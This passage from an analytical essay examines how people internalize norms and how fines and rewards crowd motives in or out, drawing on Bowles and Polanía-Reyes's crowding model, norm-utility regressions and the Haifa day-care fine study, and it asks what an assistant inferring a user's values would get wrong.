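The learner could also keep learning without the caregiver. In another test, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. A learner that practised in the new grids using only its internal reward did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's rewards. In a two-player version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player reached the square, and the learner had to move a boulder out of the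 way for that to happen. A learner with the internal model kept helping after the caregiver had gone.

When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, internalization was incomplete. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose, but the learner reached the square less often because it had found loops that the faulty model rewarded and the caregiver would not have. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that if the caregiver in the boulder game had praised the learner for moving the boulder, the learner would have taken moving boulders to be the goal. A person may likewise internalize something that her parents wanted only as a means.

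The simulation has limits as a model of B. Its equation switches from social to internal reward and never adds them, whereas under the fine B has both her guilt and the penalty. The caregiver in these experiments only gives rewards, and one who punished would presumably instill something closer to B's guilt. The internal reward is also permanent by design, because no new social rewards arrive to correct it after the caregiver leaves. Rigoli reports that in animals, a learned reward gradually stops motivating behaviour if the thing it was paired with never returns. People's ethical values seem more durable, as they mostly form in childhood and adolescence and then persist.

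### Giving each motive its own weight

People who have internalized a norm may still care about money and about other people's opinions. Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, list five influences on whether someone follows a norm: material payoffs, her personal norm, disapproval from peers, conformity and compliance with authority. "Norm-utility" models give such motives separate terms. A review by Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), *Modelling social norms*, traces them to the economist George Akerlof, whose model it writes as

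*u(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ*.

Here *x* is 1 if the person follows the norm and 0 if she breaks it, and *y* is 1 if she believes in the norm and 0 if she does not. Her material payoff is *π(x)*, and the share of people who support the norm is *ȳ*. If she breaks the norm, she therefore loses *A₁* to inner conflict if she believes in it, and *A₂ȳ* in reputation whether she does or not. Someone who privately rejects the norm may still follow it to protect her reputation.

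Akerlof's model represents a personal norm as a loss from breaking it. A later model of tipping, by Ofer Azar, represents it as a gain from keeping it, which he writes as *yx* and the review labels "moral satisfaction". For someone who can only follow a norm or break it, both versions predict the same choices, because

*−y(1 − x) = yx − y*,

and the final *y* is the same whatever she does. With *y* equal to 5, the left-hand side is B's guilt and *yx* is C's endorsement. The *y* left over is the 5 by which C is better off.

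Separating a personal norm from the other motives is easier, provided that they vary. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, analysed a game that people in Spain and China played once a day for 35 days. Each day the organisers reshuffled the participants into groups of six, and each participant chose how many of 30 points to spend on extracting a shared resource. Taking 14 was best for the group, but if everyone pursued her own payoff they would each take 24. Before choosing, the participants said what they thought was right, what they thought the others considered right, and what they expected the others to do. In a simpler notation, the model of their choices is

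*x = w₀θ + w₁y + w₂n + w₃e + w₄G*.

A participant takes an amount *x*, and *θ* is the amount that would earn her the most. Her personal norm is *y*, *n* is what she thinks others approve of, and *e* is what she expects them to do. An authority recommends the amount *G*. Her answers changed from day to day, but not all together, so a regression could estimate a separate weight for each. In both countries, participants gave the most weight to their personal norms and to what they expected others to do. They gave the least weight to their own payoff and other people's approval.

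In one version of the game, participants saw a daily message saying that 14 points each would maximise the group's profit. Gavrilets and colleagues could not estimate the message's direct effect on choices because it never changed, so they could not separate its effect from those of other constant influences. In principle, the same difficulty applies to a personal norm that a participant reports at the same level every day. The effects of the most firmly held norms may therefore be the hardest to estimate by this method.

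The results also show that people can hold a norm, apparently sincerely, without acting on it much. In Spain, the message lowered the amount that participants thought it right to take but had no effect on the average amount they took. In China, the participants who never revised their personal norms largely ignored them when choosing and relied on what they thought others did and approved of. Asking people what they think is right is therefore not enough to find out which norms they have internalized.

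Recent applications have mostly assumed the weights rather than estimated them. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (Charalambous, 2025) simulates vaccination decisions, giving personal norms more weight when people are confident in their own information and other people's approval more weight when they are not. These shifts are based on earlier findings, but the simulation does not test them.

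Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, tested the effect of adding the terms to the instructions of three language models. They asked the models what a user should do in a two-person game where cooperating earns more only if the other person does not cooperate, and told them what share of the user's community believed in cooperating. Without the added terms, the models tended to recommend cooperation less often as the share rose, as a player would if she took the community's belief as a sign that she could exploit her partner. When the instructions said that the user cared about conformity and consistency as well as money, the models generally recommended cooperation more often as the share rose. An assistant may thus know about a norm and use it only to predict other people. To serve B or C, it would also need to know that the norm motivates her.

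### Inside or outside, wanted or unwanted

Internalization is usually a claim about where a motive comes from. A person may or may not be glad to have a motive, whether or not it is internalized.

| | She would rather be without it | She is glad to have it |
|---|---|---|
| From outside | A's fine | A forfeit that she asks a friend to collect if she skips a week |
| From inside | B's guilt, if she wishes it gone | C's endorsement |

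A designer who removes whatever comes from outside will keep B's guilt and discard the forfeit, while one who removes whatever the person does not want will discard the guilt and keep the forfeit. The guilt term and the simulated internal reward only distinguish internal motives from external ones, because neither includes an attitude towards the motive itself. Self-determination theory comes closer to distinguishing wanted motives from unwanted ones, since it separates guilt from what a person considers important. Which distinction a designer should use depends partly on whether guilt ever belongs among a person's own values.

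To tell B from C, we can ask each whether she would still sort if she could skip it without feeling guilty. Without guilt, B has nothing to offset the effort of 4, so her honest answer is no, while C's is yes. B may not answer honestly, though, because she may feel guilty about saying no. Asking whether people ought to sort would not distinguish them, since both would say yes.

Real choices are better evidence. If B and C were offered a move to the town without a sorting scheme, B would pay to go and C would pay to stay. The city could also lower its standard, to glass and paper for instance. The guilt term is zero for anyone who meets the standard, so B would sort only glass and paper, while C might go on sorting plastic because she thinks it worthwhile. This test is weaker, since B may have internalized the old standard and still feel guilty about not sorting plastic.

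### Habits, imagined observers and hidden bins

The definition of an internalized norm also has to exclude people who keep sorting for other reasons, such as habit. Someone who has sorted for ten years may drop a bottle into the right bin without thinking. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (2018) translates explanations of why people follow norms into reinforcement learning terms, in which a habit forms when a learner repeats actions that have brought reward. Rigoli notes that after long training, animals keep performing an action even when its outcome has lost its value, whereas after short training they stop. A might therefore keep sorting out of habit for some weeks after the repeal, and an observer who checked too early would wrongly conclude that she had internalized the norm.

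Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation suggests that a better check is whether someone adapts when circumstances change. The copy that had stopped learning was in effect acting on habit, and it did worse when the number of obstacles changed, while the learner with an internal reward found new routes. If the city redesigns its bins, someone who sorts only from habit has no reason to learn the new system. B and C do, because B would feel guilty about getting it wrong and C still wants the rubbish sorted.

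People can fear an absent observer with or without believing that he is watching. A woman who believes that her dead father can see her bin and will punish her expects a penalty from someone else. Although her belief is false, she has not internalized the norm, and she would stop sorting if she lost the belief. Another woman knows that nobody can see, but she pictures her father's face and winces whenever she reaches for the wrong bin. She expects no penalty, so she has internalized the norm, and she has no false belief to correct. She is like B, except that she pictures someone when she feels guilty. Many people are probably somewhere in between, since a person can know that a room is empty and still feel watched.

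A householder may also care what her neighbours would think if they knew, while being sure that they never will. Something similar seems to have happened in the resource game, where what participants thought others approved of had a small influence on what they took, even though they changed groups every day and so had little reason to fear retaliation. This householder expects no penalty and keeps sorting, so by the definition she has internalized a norm. But if she discovered that her neighbours think sorting is a waste of time, she would stop, while B and C would carry on. She has internalized the norm of doing what her neighbours approve of, which for now requires sorting. An assistant that recorded her as someone who values sorting would be wrong about her once her neighbours stopped approving of it.

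## How a penalty can change the motive it is added to

The city's fine for not sorting leaves B's and C's motives for sorting unchanged, but so far the example has simply assumed that it lowers the value D places on sorting from 5 to 2. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) gives a formula for such changes and surveys fifty experiments in which incentives seem to have strengthened or weakened people's other motives.

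They use "social preferences" for all the motives that lead people to help others more than their own material payoff would warrant, including altruism, ethical commitments and pleasure in helping. They open with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the White House in the early 1950s. Friday meetings often ran late into the evening, and nobody objected when the chairman suggested continuing on Saturday. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. Perhaps the staff felt less important once they were paid overtime. Or the chairman may have stopped calling meetings that now cost money, without anyone's motives changing. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know what people would have done if the payment had not affected their motives.

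### Separability and the crowding model

Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), an earlier draft under the same title, includes a test for separability. It compares the effect of raising the incentive and the person's values together with the sum of the effects of raising each alone. If the two are equal, the incentive and the values are separable. If the joint effect is larger, the incentive crowds values in, and if it is smaller, the incentive crowds them out. For example, someone with no interest in sorting has a motive of 0. A fine of 3 alone would raise it to 3, and a value of 5 alone would raise it to 5, so together they should produce 8 if they are separable. D has both, but her motive is only 5, which indicates crowding out.

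In the 2012 model, each member of a community chooses how much to contribute to a project that benefits everyone. Her utility is

*u = φA − g(a) + as + av*.

Here *a* is her own contribution and *A* is the total from all members. Each unit of the total is worth *φ* to her, and contributing costs her *g(a)*, which rises more and more steeply. The incentive *s* is a subsidy on each unit she contributes. Her values add *v* per unit, where *v* covers every motive unrelated to material payoffs. She contributes until the cost of one more unit equals *φ + s + v*.

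If *v* were constant, this would be the additive model again. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes let it depend on the incentive:

*v = λ₀(1 + 1{s > 0} λ_c + s λ_m)*.

The baseline *λ₀* is the person's value when there is no incentive, and it is never negative. The term *1{s > 0}* equals 1 if there is any incentive and 0 otherwise. It switches on the categorical effect *λ_c*, the proportion by which the mere presence of an incentive raises or lowers her value. The marginal effect *λ_m* is the further proportional change for each unit of the incentive. Either effect can be positive or negative. If both are zero, the model is separable.

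When someone introduces an incentive of size *s* where there was none, the person's total motive changes, for each unit of the incentive, by

*1 + λ₀(λ_c / s + λ_m)*.

The 1 in the expression is the direct effect of the money, and the rest is the effect on her values. Crowding out occurs when the whole expression is less than 1, and crowding in when it is more than 1. Crowding out is strong when the expression is below 0, which means she contributes less than she would have without the incentive. Categorical crowding out lowers her motive once, as soon as there is any incentive, while marginal crowding out makes each extra unit of the incentive less effective.

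An incentive can therefore have its intended effect and still crowd out the motive it is added to. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think people often misread these experiments, taking an effect in the intended direction as proof that motives have not changed. Because *λ₀* multiplies both effects, the model also implies that the people who care most can lose the most motivation. Several experiments that measured people's social preferences independently found this pattern.

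### D's fine in the model

A fine for not sorting affects D's choice in the same way as a payment for sorting, since either makes sorting better by 3 compared with not sorting. The variable *a* is 1 if she sorts and 0 if she doesn't, and sorting lowers her payoff by 4. One household's rubbish makes almost no difference to her own surroundings, so *φ* can be 0. Her baseline *λ₀* is 5, so if *λ_c* is −0.6 and *λ_m* is 0, her value under any fine is 5 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.

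| Fine | D's own value | Total motive | What D does | What an additive learner expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | sorts | sorts |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stops | sorts |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | sorts | sorts |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | sorts | sorts |

The learner in the last column has observed her only with no fine and with a fine of 3, so it again gives the fine no weight and estimates her value at 5. It will therefore mispredict how she responds to a small fine. If she follows the logit formula with σ equal to 1, it will predict that she sorts in 73 per cent of weeks under a fine of 1, when she will sort in 27 per cent.

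Marginal crowding out can be harder to detect. Suppose that *λ_c* is 0 and *λ_m* is −0.2. D's value is then 5 − *s*. Each unit of the fine lowers this value by as much as it adds in penalty, so her motive stays at 5 whatever the fine. The additive learner predicts her sorting perfectly but wrongly models her as indifferent to fines. An assistant that relied on this model would let her parking tickets accumulate.

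The fine also makes D worse off, even though she behaves as before. Before the fine, she got 5 − 4 = 1 from sorting. With the fine, she avoids a charge by sorting but receives nothing, so she gets 2 − 4 = −2. Treating the fine as a payment therefore predicts her choices correctly but misstates her welfare.

The city has gained nothing from her either, but it need not drop the fine. With categorical crowding out, each unit of the fine above 3 adds fully to her motive, so a fine of 6 would make her sort more reliably than no fine. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare this to a doctor who finds a treatment weaker than he thought and may respond by prescribing a stronger dose.

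### Why a fine might lower someone's value

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes propose four mechanisms. In one, which they call "bad news", people may infer something unwelcome about whoever set the incentive. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, German students acting as investors sent money to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the money, and the trustee decided how much to return. Each investor asked for a specific amount and could threaten to fine a trustee who returned less. When investors demanded most of the gains, trustees under threat returned 22 per cent of what they could have kept, against 60 per cent for trustees whose investors had chosen not to threaten a fine. When the demand was fair, the threat made no significant difference. This suggests that trustees were reacting to greed, but a greedy demand is also more expensive to meet, so paying the fine may have been cheaper. D might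 take the city's fine as a sign that the city thinks residents are lazy.

An incentive may also change what kind of situation people think they are in, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call moral disengagement. Researchers in 15 societies had people divide money between themselves and a passive recipient, with and without an onlooker who could pay to fine them for a stingy division. The prospect of a fine made people significantly more generous in only two societies, and less generous in four. Without the onlooker, Muslims and Christians gave 23 per cent more than people who belonged to no world religion. With the onlooker, the difference was only 7 per cent as large. The fine seems to have made people treat a moral question as a financial one. Similarly, D may have started to think of sorting as one more expense to keep down.

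People may resent the incentive as an attempt to control them. Falk and Kosfeld let Swiss students acting as employers set a minimum for what their employees produced. More than half of the employees who faced a minimum produced only that much, and employers who set a low minimum earned on average half as much as those who set none. Most employees also took the minimum as a sign of distrust, so bad news probably contributed to their response too. In a later experiment by Schnedler and Vadovic, the employees themselves imposed the controls, and the negative response disappeared.

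These three mechanisms act on a person while the incentive is in place. The fourth, altered preference learning, acts on how people acquire their values in the first place. In a model by Hwang and Bowles, people tend to adopt whichever type of character seems common or does well. Someone who sees a neighbour sorting when there is no fine can tell that the neighbour cares. Under a fine, the neighbour may only be saving money. If *p* is the true share of civic-minded people, observers perceive a share of

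*p(1 + 1{s > 0} Λ_c + s Λ_m)*,

where the capital lambdas are zero or negative. Incentives thus make public spirit look rarer than it is, and conformists then move away from it. The subsidy also makes civic-minded behaviour pay better, which encourages people to adopt it, so the share can still rise overall. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes admit that no experiment has tested this mechanism directly. Acquiring a value, they suggest, is like acquiring an accent, and an experiment that lasts a few hours will not capture it.

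Their survey covers more than 26,000 people from 36 countries. They judge that 49 per cent of the experiments are consistent with moral disengagement, 29 per cent with bad news, 25 per cent with aversion to control and 18 per cent with altered learning, while 31 per cent show crowding in. The groups overlap, and the classification is partly guesswork because few of the experimenters set out to learn why separability fails. The percentages also don't measure how common crowding is in ordinary life, because the survey includes only experiments that could test separability. These put people in situations where they could share or cooperate, so there were social preferences to crowd out.

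The mechanism matters for a learner because it determines what else could change D's value. If the fine conveys bad news, *λ_c* depends on who imposed it. If D dislikes being controlled, *λ_c* depends on whether she had a say in the fine. In either case, *λ_c* describes D's relationship with her city more than D herself.

### Estimating crowding from experiments

Few of the experiments show what people would have done under separability, but *Relative rewards within team-based compensation* (Irlenbusch and Ruchala, 2008) does. In that experiment, 192 German students chose how much effort to contribute to a team, from 0 to 120. In some conditions, the team's highest contributor won a bonus of either 12 or 60. The experimenters had set all the payoffs, so they knew how much a purely self-interested student would contribute.

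| Bonus | Self-interested contribution | Predicted under separability | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 37.04 | 37.04 |
| 12 | 30 | 42.04 | 38.27 |
| 60 | 50 | 62.04 | 53.12 |

Without a bonus, students contributed 12.04 more than self-interest required. If separability held, this surplus would have stayed the same, but it fell to 8.27 under the low bonus and 3.12 under the high one. The high bonus raised contributions, but only to slightly above what selfish students would have chosen.

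To separate the two kinds of crowding out, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes drew a straight line through the averages for the low and high bonus. Its slope is 0.31, so each extra unit of bonus brought 0.31 units of effort. Under separability it would have brought 0.42, so the marginal effect was 26 per cent weaker. Extended back to a bonus of almost nothing, the line gives a contribution of 34.55. That is about 2.5 less than students gave with no bonus, so the mere existence of a bonus removed 21 per cent of the original surplus of 12.04.

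These figures are rougher than they look. A straight line always fits two points, so the data cannot show whether the response was linear. The estimate of 21 per cent also depends on the small difference between the contribution under the low bonus and the contribution without a bonus, which was not significant.

The bonus was also a prize in a contest, and Irlenbusch and Ruchala suggest that competition crowded out voluntary cooperation. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams* (Dutcher, 2024) reports a more recent laboratory experiment in which competitive incentives generally did worse than non-competitive ones, and a larger bonus did not produce enough effort to make up for the help that team members stopped giving each other. But a selfish person would also stop helping a rival for a prize, so a loss of help does not by itself show that anyone's values changed.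 A fine for not sorting involves no such rivalry, so D's case may differ.

A learner watching a real household lacks the column of self-interested contributions. Write *w* for the weight that D gives to each unit of the fine, which the example has taken to be 1. Her log-odds of sorting under a fine of *s* are

*λ₀(1 + λ_c) + s(w + λ₀λ_m) − c*.

The learner can find the slope *w + λ₀λ_m* by varying the fine, but it can't separate the slope's two parts. A woman who cares little about money and a woman whose values shrink as the fine grows can have the same slope. The formula is an improvement because previously every new level of the fine added an unknown, but the learner still needs outside evidence about how much a woman cares about money.

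Incentives can also strengthen values. In *Norms from outside and from inside*, Cardenas (2004) had 265 users of rural ecosystems in Colombia play a game in which each decided how much to take from a shared resource. Without a fine, they took on average 44 per cent less than the amount that would have earned them the most. With a small fine and a one-in-five chance of inspection, they took 55 per cent less than the most profitable amount after accounting for the fine, an increase in restraint of a quarter by this measure.

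A larger fine had almost no further effect. According to Bowles and Polanía Reyes, each extra unit of the fine reduced extraction by 0.002, compared with 0.04 under separability. The larger fine also lowered the most profitable level of extraction, and the villagers now took 34 per cent more than that level. The 2009 draft calls this anti-social, on the grounds that they gave up money to over-exploit the resource. Since they hardly changed how much they took, it seems more likely that they were paying little attention to the size of the fine. Cardenas regards the fine as a signal that the resource was a common concern. But when he introduced the fines, he also announced the level of extraction that was best for the group, and this announcement may have contributed to the effect.

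An earlier experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, with 112 people from forest areas of Colombia, had the opposite result. A weakly enforced fine made players more self-interested and failed to protect the resource in the longer run. Cardenas (2011), in *Social Norms and Behavior in the Local Commons*, drew on sessions with about a thousand villagers and students and found that people responded to a fine in the expected direction, but that its cost to them was not enough to explain how their behaviour changed. The evidence that fines have an effect beyond their cost is therefore stronger than the evidence about the direction of that effect.

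### Reversible and lasting change

A fine might weaken D's value only while the fine is in force, or it might change her permanently. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes explain the difference with their own diets. Living in Italy, they eat much more pasta than they did in their home countries. Their taste for pasta is "state-dependent" if they go back to arepas in Bogotá or potatoes in Santa Fe when they move home, and "endogenous" if they keep eating pasta there because living in Italy has changed what they like.

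Repealing the fine is D's equivalent of going home. If the change in her is reversible, *1{s > 0}* returns to 0 and her value returns to 5. If it is lasting, the fine has changed *λ₀* itself from 5 to 2. In the July 2009 version of their paper, Bowles and Polanía Reyes allow for a lasting change by letting the lambdas depend on past as well as present incentives.

Some experiments seem to show a lasting change in motive. Falkinger and colleagues gave Swiss students an incentive to contribute to a public good and later withdrew it. These students then contributed 26 per cent less than students who had never had the incentive. Reeson and Tisdell required a minimum contribution from Australian students for a few rounds, and after they removed the requirement, contributions were 20 per cent lower than before the requirement. Outside the laboratory, Burks and colleagues found that bicycle messengers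 whose employers paid them by performance were 12 to 15 per cent more likely to betray a cooperative partner in an unrelated game. They chose their sample to limit the risk that selfish people had sought out such jobs.

The laboratory results are weak evidence that values changed, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes partly acknowledge. A student who contributes less after the incentive is removed may have learned that other people are selfish, or may have concluded from the removal that contributing no longer matters. Similarly, D might stop sorting after the repeal because she thinks the city now sends everything to landfill. She would still value sorting, and would start again if she learned otherwise. The messengers' exposure was much longer, which makes a real change in values more plausible, but they were not randomly assigned to their employers.

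### Is the baseline the true reward?

One premise in the argument against a single split was that penalties alter people's motives. With the crowding model, a defender of true rewards can accept this. D's value changes with the fine, but the function that links them stays the same. Similarly, a man who wants an umbrella only when it rains has stable preferences, and a learner can allow for them by including the weather in its description of the situation. It can include the fine in the same way, so an assistant uses a value of 2 while the fine is in force and 5 after the repeal.

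If the change in D is reversible, this defence works. She has a definite value in every situation, and her case gives no reason to call her motives ill-defined. But the defender usually wants more than this, namely that *λ₀* is what she really values and the 2 is a distortion. The function does not support that, because we can rewrite it with the fine as the normal condition:

*v = 2(1 + 1.5 × 1{s = 0})*.

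This gives 2 under any fine and 2 × 2.5 = 5 without one, as before. D's baseline is now 2, and removing the fine crowds her values in. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes start from zero because they are advising a planner who is considering an incentive, which is a good reason in the planner's case but has no bearing on D.

A better reason to favour her behaviour without incentives is that a fine is a deliberate attempt to change what she does, so her behaviour without it owes less to other people's pressure. This is persuasive if she has merely stopped thinking about why sorting matters, but much less so when incentives crowd values in. In an experiment by Shinada and Yamagishi, students at Hokkaido University cooperated more when they were assured that others who failed to cooperate would be punished, although they faced no punishment themselves. They apparently wanted to cooperate all along but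 cared more about not being exploited. Their behaviour with penalties in place showed more accurately what they wanted, and a designer who looked only at their behaviour without penalties would have mistaken fear of exploitation for a lack of public spirit.

There may be more than one state without incentives. In Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment, trustees returned more when the investor could have threatened a fine and chose not to than when no fine was available, although the incentive was zero in both cases. Similarly, D may feel differently about a city that has never considered fining her than about one that debated a fine and decided to trust its residents. The two cities could therefore give her different values at *s* = 0, but the formula allows only one.

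In the reversible case, an assistant that only arranges D's rubbish collection can avoid the question by using whichever value fits the present situation. It cannot do this when helping her choose between a flat in a district with fines and one in a district without them, because the function gives her value of sorting in each district but not which district she would rather live in. Watching her sort would not reveal that preference either, just as watching B did not reveal that B would gain by moving to the town without a sorting scheme.

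The defence is weaker if the change in motive outlasts the fine. The function is then stable only if it includes D's history as well as the present fine. The defender can add the history, but everyone's motives depend on their circumstances and their past, so having such a function no longer distinguishes people who have a true reward from people who don't. The designer could go back to using D's value in the absence of incentives, but D has two such values, 5 before the fine and 2 after its repeal.

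## How often penalties displace motives in practice

In the example, the fine removes three fifths of the value D places on sorting. How seriously such changes threaten the split between reward and penalty depends on how common and how large crowding out is among real people, and on whether it outlasts the penalty.

### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known case, a study of how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child who was still there. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it. After four weeks of counting late collections, six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected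 more than ten minutes late. The other four centres never had a fine. Twelve weeks later, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

The fine was small but not trivial. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75. Parents paid the centre's owner with their monthly bill, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra.

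The researchers' figures for each centre give these averages for late arrivals per centre per week:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | Last four weeks of the fine (weeks 13–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and hardly changed from the fine's last four weeks to the period after it ended. The average for the whole fine period was lower than the average afterwards (16.4 late pick-ups per centre per week, against 18.7) only because lateness took some weeks to climb. Most parents were still punctual. The six centres had 202 children, which makes 1,010 pick-ups in a five-day week, and the share of late ones rose from about 5 per cent to about 11.

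A learner that assumes a fixed reward and a known penalty cannot fit these numbers. In such a learner, the log-odds of a late pick-up are *m − w*, where *m* is the balance of the parents' own reasons for and against being late, and *w* is the weight of the fine. Before the fine, *w* is zero, so *m* is −3.0. During the fine, the log-odds were −2.2, so *w* would have to be −0.8, which would mean that parents liked paying fines. Even with a negative *w*, the learner would not fit the last four weeks, when the fine was zero again. It would predict log-odds of −3.0, but they were −2.1. A general drift towards lateness cannot explain the difference, since the centres without a fine showed no such trend.

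### Two explanations for the parents' behaviour

The additive model assumes that the parents' reward is fixed and that the learner knows the penalty they face. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong, and most people who cite the study think it is the first. On this price reading, which gave the paper its title, parents had seen the teacher as a kind person whose patience they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they saw her time as a service they could buy, so they had no reason to feel guilty about being late.

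To explain why parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that three norms for three facts is not an elegant theory. To support it, they describe another of their experiments, in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee of 60 shekels. Some also earned 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group that earned 0.10 shekels did worse than all the others, including the group that had heard no mention of further payment. If the price reading is correct, the parents are like D in the lasting case.

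The other explanation is that the fine changed parents' beliefs about the consequences of lateness, not their values. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could imagine that repeated lateness might have serious consequences, such as the loss of the child's place. When the centre introduced a fine, they had reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game in which some owners can expel a child and others can only impose a fine. Parents do not know which kind of owner they have, so they limit their lateness. An owner who imposes a fine reveals that she cannot expel a child. Parents then come as late as they like, and they continue after she withdraws the fine because they still know she cannot expel a child.

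Suppose that being late is always worth 15 shekels to a father, whether or not there is a fine. Before the fine, he thinks each late pick-up carries a 1 per cent chance of losing his child's place, which is worth 2,000 shekels to him, so he expects lateness to cost 20 shekels and comes on time. Under the fine he expects it to cost 10 shekels, and after the repeal nothing, so he comes late in both periods.

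For this father, reward and penalty can still be separated. A designer who subtracted the 10 shekels posted on the notice board would be making a mistake, because the father was responding to the penalty he expected, which fell from 20 shekels to 10 and then to 0. Finding out what people expect is harder than reading a notice, but a learner that could do it could still assume separability.

Gneezy and Rustichini mention another possibility in which values also stay the same. A teacher who has to wait for one child loses little more by waiting for a second. A considerate parent who would never make her wait for his child alone may therefore worry less about being late once several others are, and lateness at a centre could then sustain itself. This helps explain why the lateness persisted, but not why a fine would have made the first parents late. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data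 cannot refute either of the two main explanations.

### The follow-up, and what could settle the matter

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe. He knew Israel as a country where people rarely enforce rules, and he looked into how the researchers had collected the data. Econlib, an economics website, quoted him in 2005 as saying that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers.

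*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) adopted some of his suggestions, and the managers agreed to let him telephone them. It ran for 18 weeks in ten centres, six with the same 10-shekel fine and four as controls. Lateness again rose under the fine. It rose further after the fine ended, and this time the increase was statistically significant. That fits both explanations, because lateness was now free whether parents saw it as a commodity or merely knew that the owner was lenient.

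The follow-up also recorded each family separately. Where there was a fine, the families who had been late most often beforehand showed the largest increase. This can still fit the price reading, even though one would expect the most conscientious parents to have the most guilt to lose, because the same change in motive would produce a bigger increase among habitual latecomers. A shift of 0.9 in log-odds raises the lateness rate from 5 to 11 per cent for one family and from 20 to 38 per cent for another.

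Other data could distinguish between the explanations. If a contract spelled out every consequence of lateness from the start, parents would have nothing to infer from a new fine, so a rise in lateness would support the view that they treat the fine as a price. Families who move to another centre know nothing about its owner, so they should become punctual again if they had only learned that the old owner was lenient. If their attitude to teachers' time had changed, they might still come late. Researchers could also ask parents, before and after the fine, what they think happens to people who are often late.

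Another test is to change who receives the fine. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) offered people a contract to do a tedious task. Those who accepted could keep their pay without doing the work, but their partner then had more to do. Depending on the version of the contract, defaulters paid their partner nothing, a fine too low to compensate for the extra work, or a fine proportional to it.

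On average, people performed equally well under all three contracts. But when there was a fine, people whom a separate measure classed as pro-social performed much worse, while selfish people performed better. When the fine was paid to the experimenter instead of the partner, it no longer looked like a payment for the partner's trouble, and it made the pro-social people more reliable.

Kornhauser and colleagues take this as causal evidence for the price reading, and it does show that people treat a fine differently when it resembles a purchase. It is less clear that anyone's values changed. Someone who cares about her partner's welfare has less reason to do the work when she knows the partner will be fairly compensated than when the partner will get nothing. A constant concern for the partner would therefore produce much of the pattern, though it explains the low-fine result less well, because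 that fine did not cover the extra work. This explanation also does not apply directly to Haifa, where the teacher waited but the owner kept the money.

Survey experiments modelled on the day-care study have had quite different results. Respondents who imagined themselves as parents said they would be late less often under a fine, and their answers returned to their starting level once the imagined fine ended. The same happened with a fine for under-reporting income. The answers showed very little sign that the fine had displaced social motives, or that it had changed worries about other consequences in the way the leniency explanation requires. However, respondents did not have twelve weeks to get used to a fine, as the day-care parents did, and people may not know how they would react to one.

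### Pooled results on rewards

There are few experiments on fines, and the large reviews deal mostly with rewards. Evidence about rewards is still relevant because the crowding model in the previous section treats a fine for not sorting and a payment for sorting alike. However, a person may resent a threat more than an offer.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Typically, people work on something interesting, such as a puzzle, with or without a reward. The experimenters then leave them free to stop and measure how long they continue. Rewards for taking part reduced this free-choice activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 means that the average rewarded person continued for less time than about two thirds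 of unrewarded people.

Rewards for taking part or finishing reduced people's stated interest too, but by less than half as much. Praise increased both measures by about a third of a standard deviation. Tangible rewards did more harm to children than to college students.

These results show a motive declining after the incentive has gone, so they are relevant to the lasting case. But the motive in them is enjoyment, and D thought sorting was worth doing but never enjoyed it. Losing interest in a puzzle is different from ceasing to care about a norm. An hour-long laboratory session also cannot show whether the interest comes back the following week.

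People's own motives also continue to matter while they are earning a reward. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) pooled results from more than 212,000 people at school, at work and in physical activities. People with more interest in a task performed better whether or not there was an incentive, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. The link was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance. Crowding out could explain this, but the link would also weaken if the incentive got less interested people to work harder and so narrowed the gap in performance.

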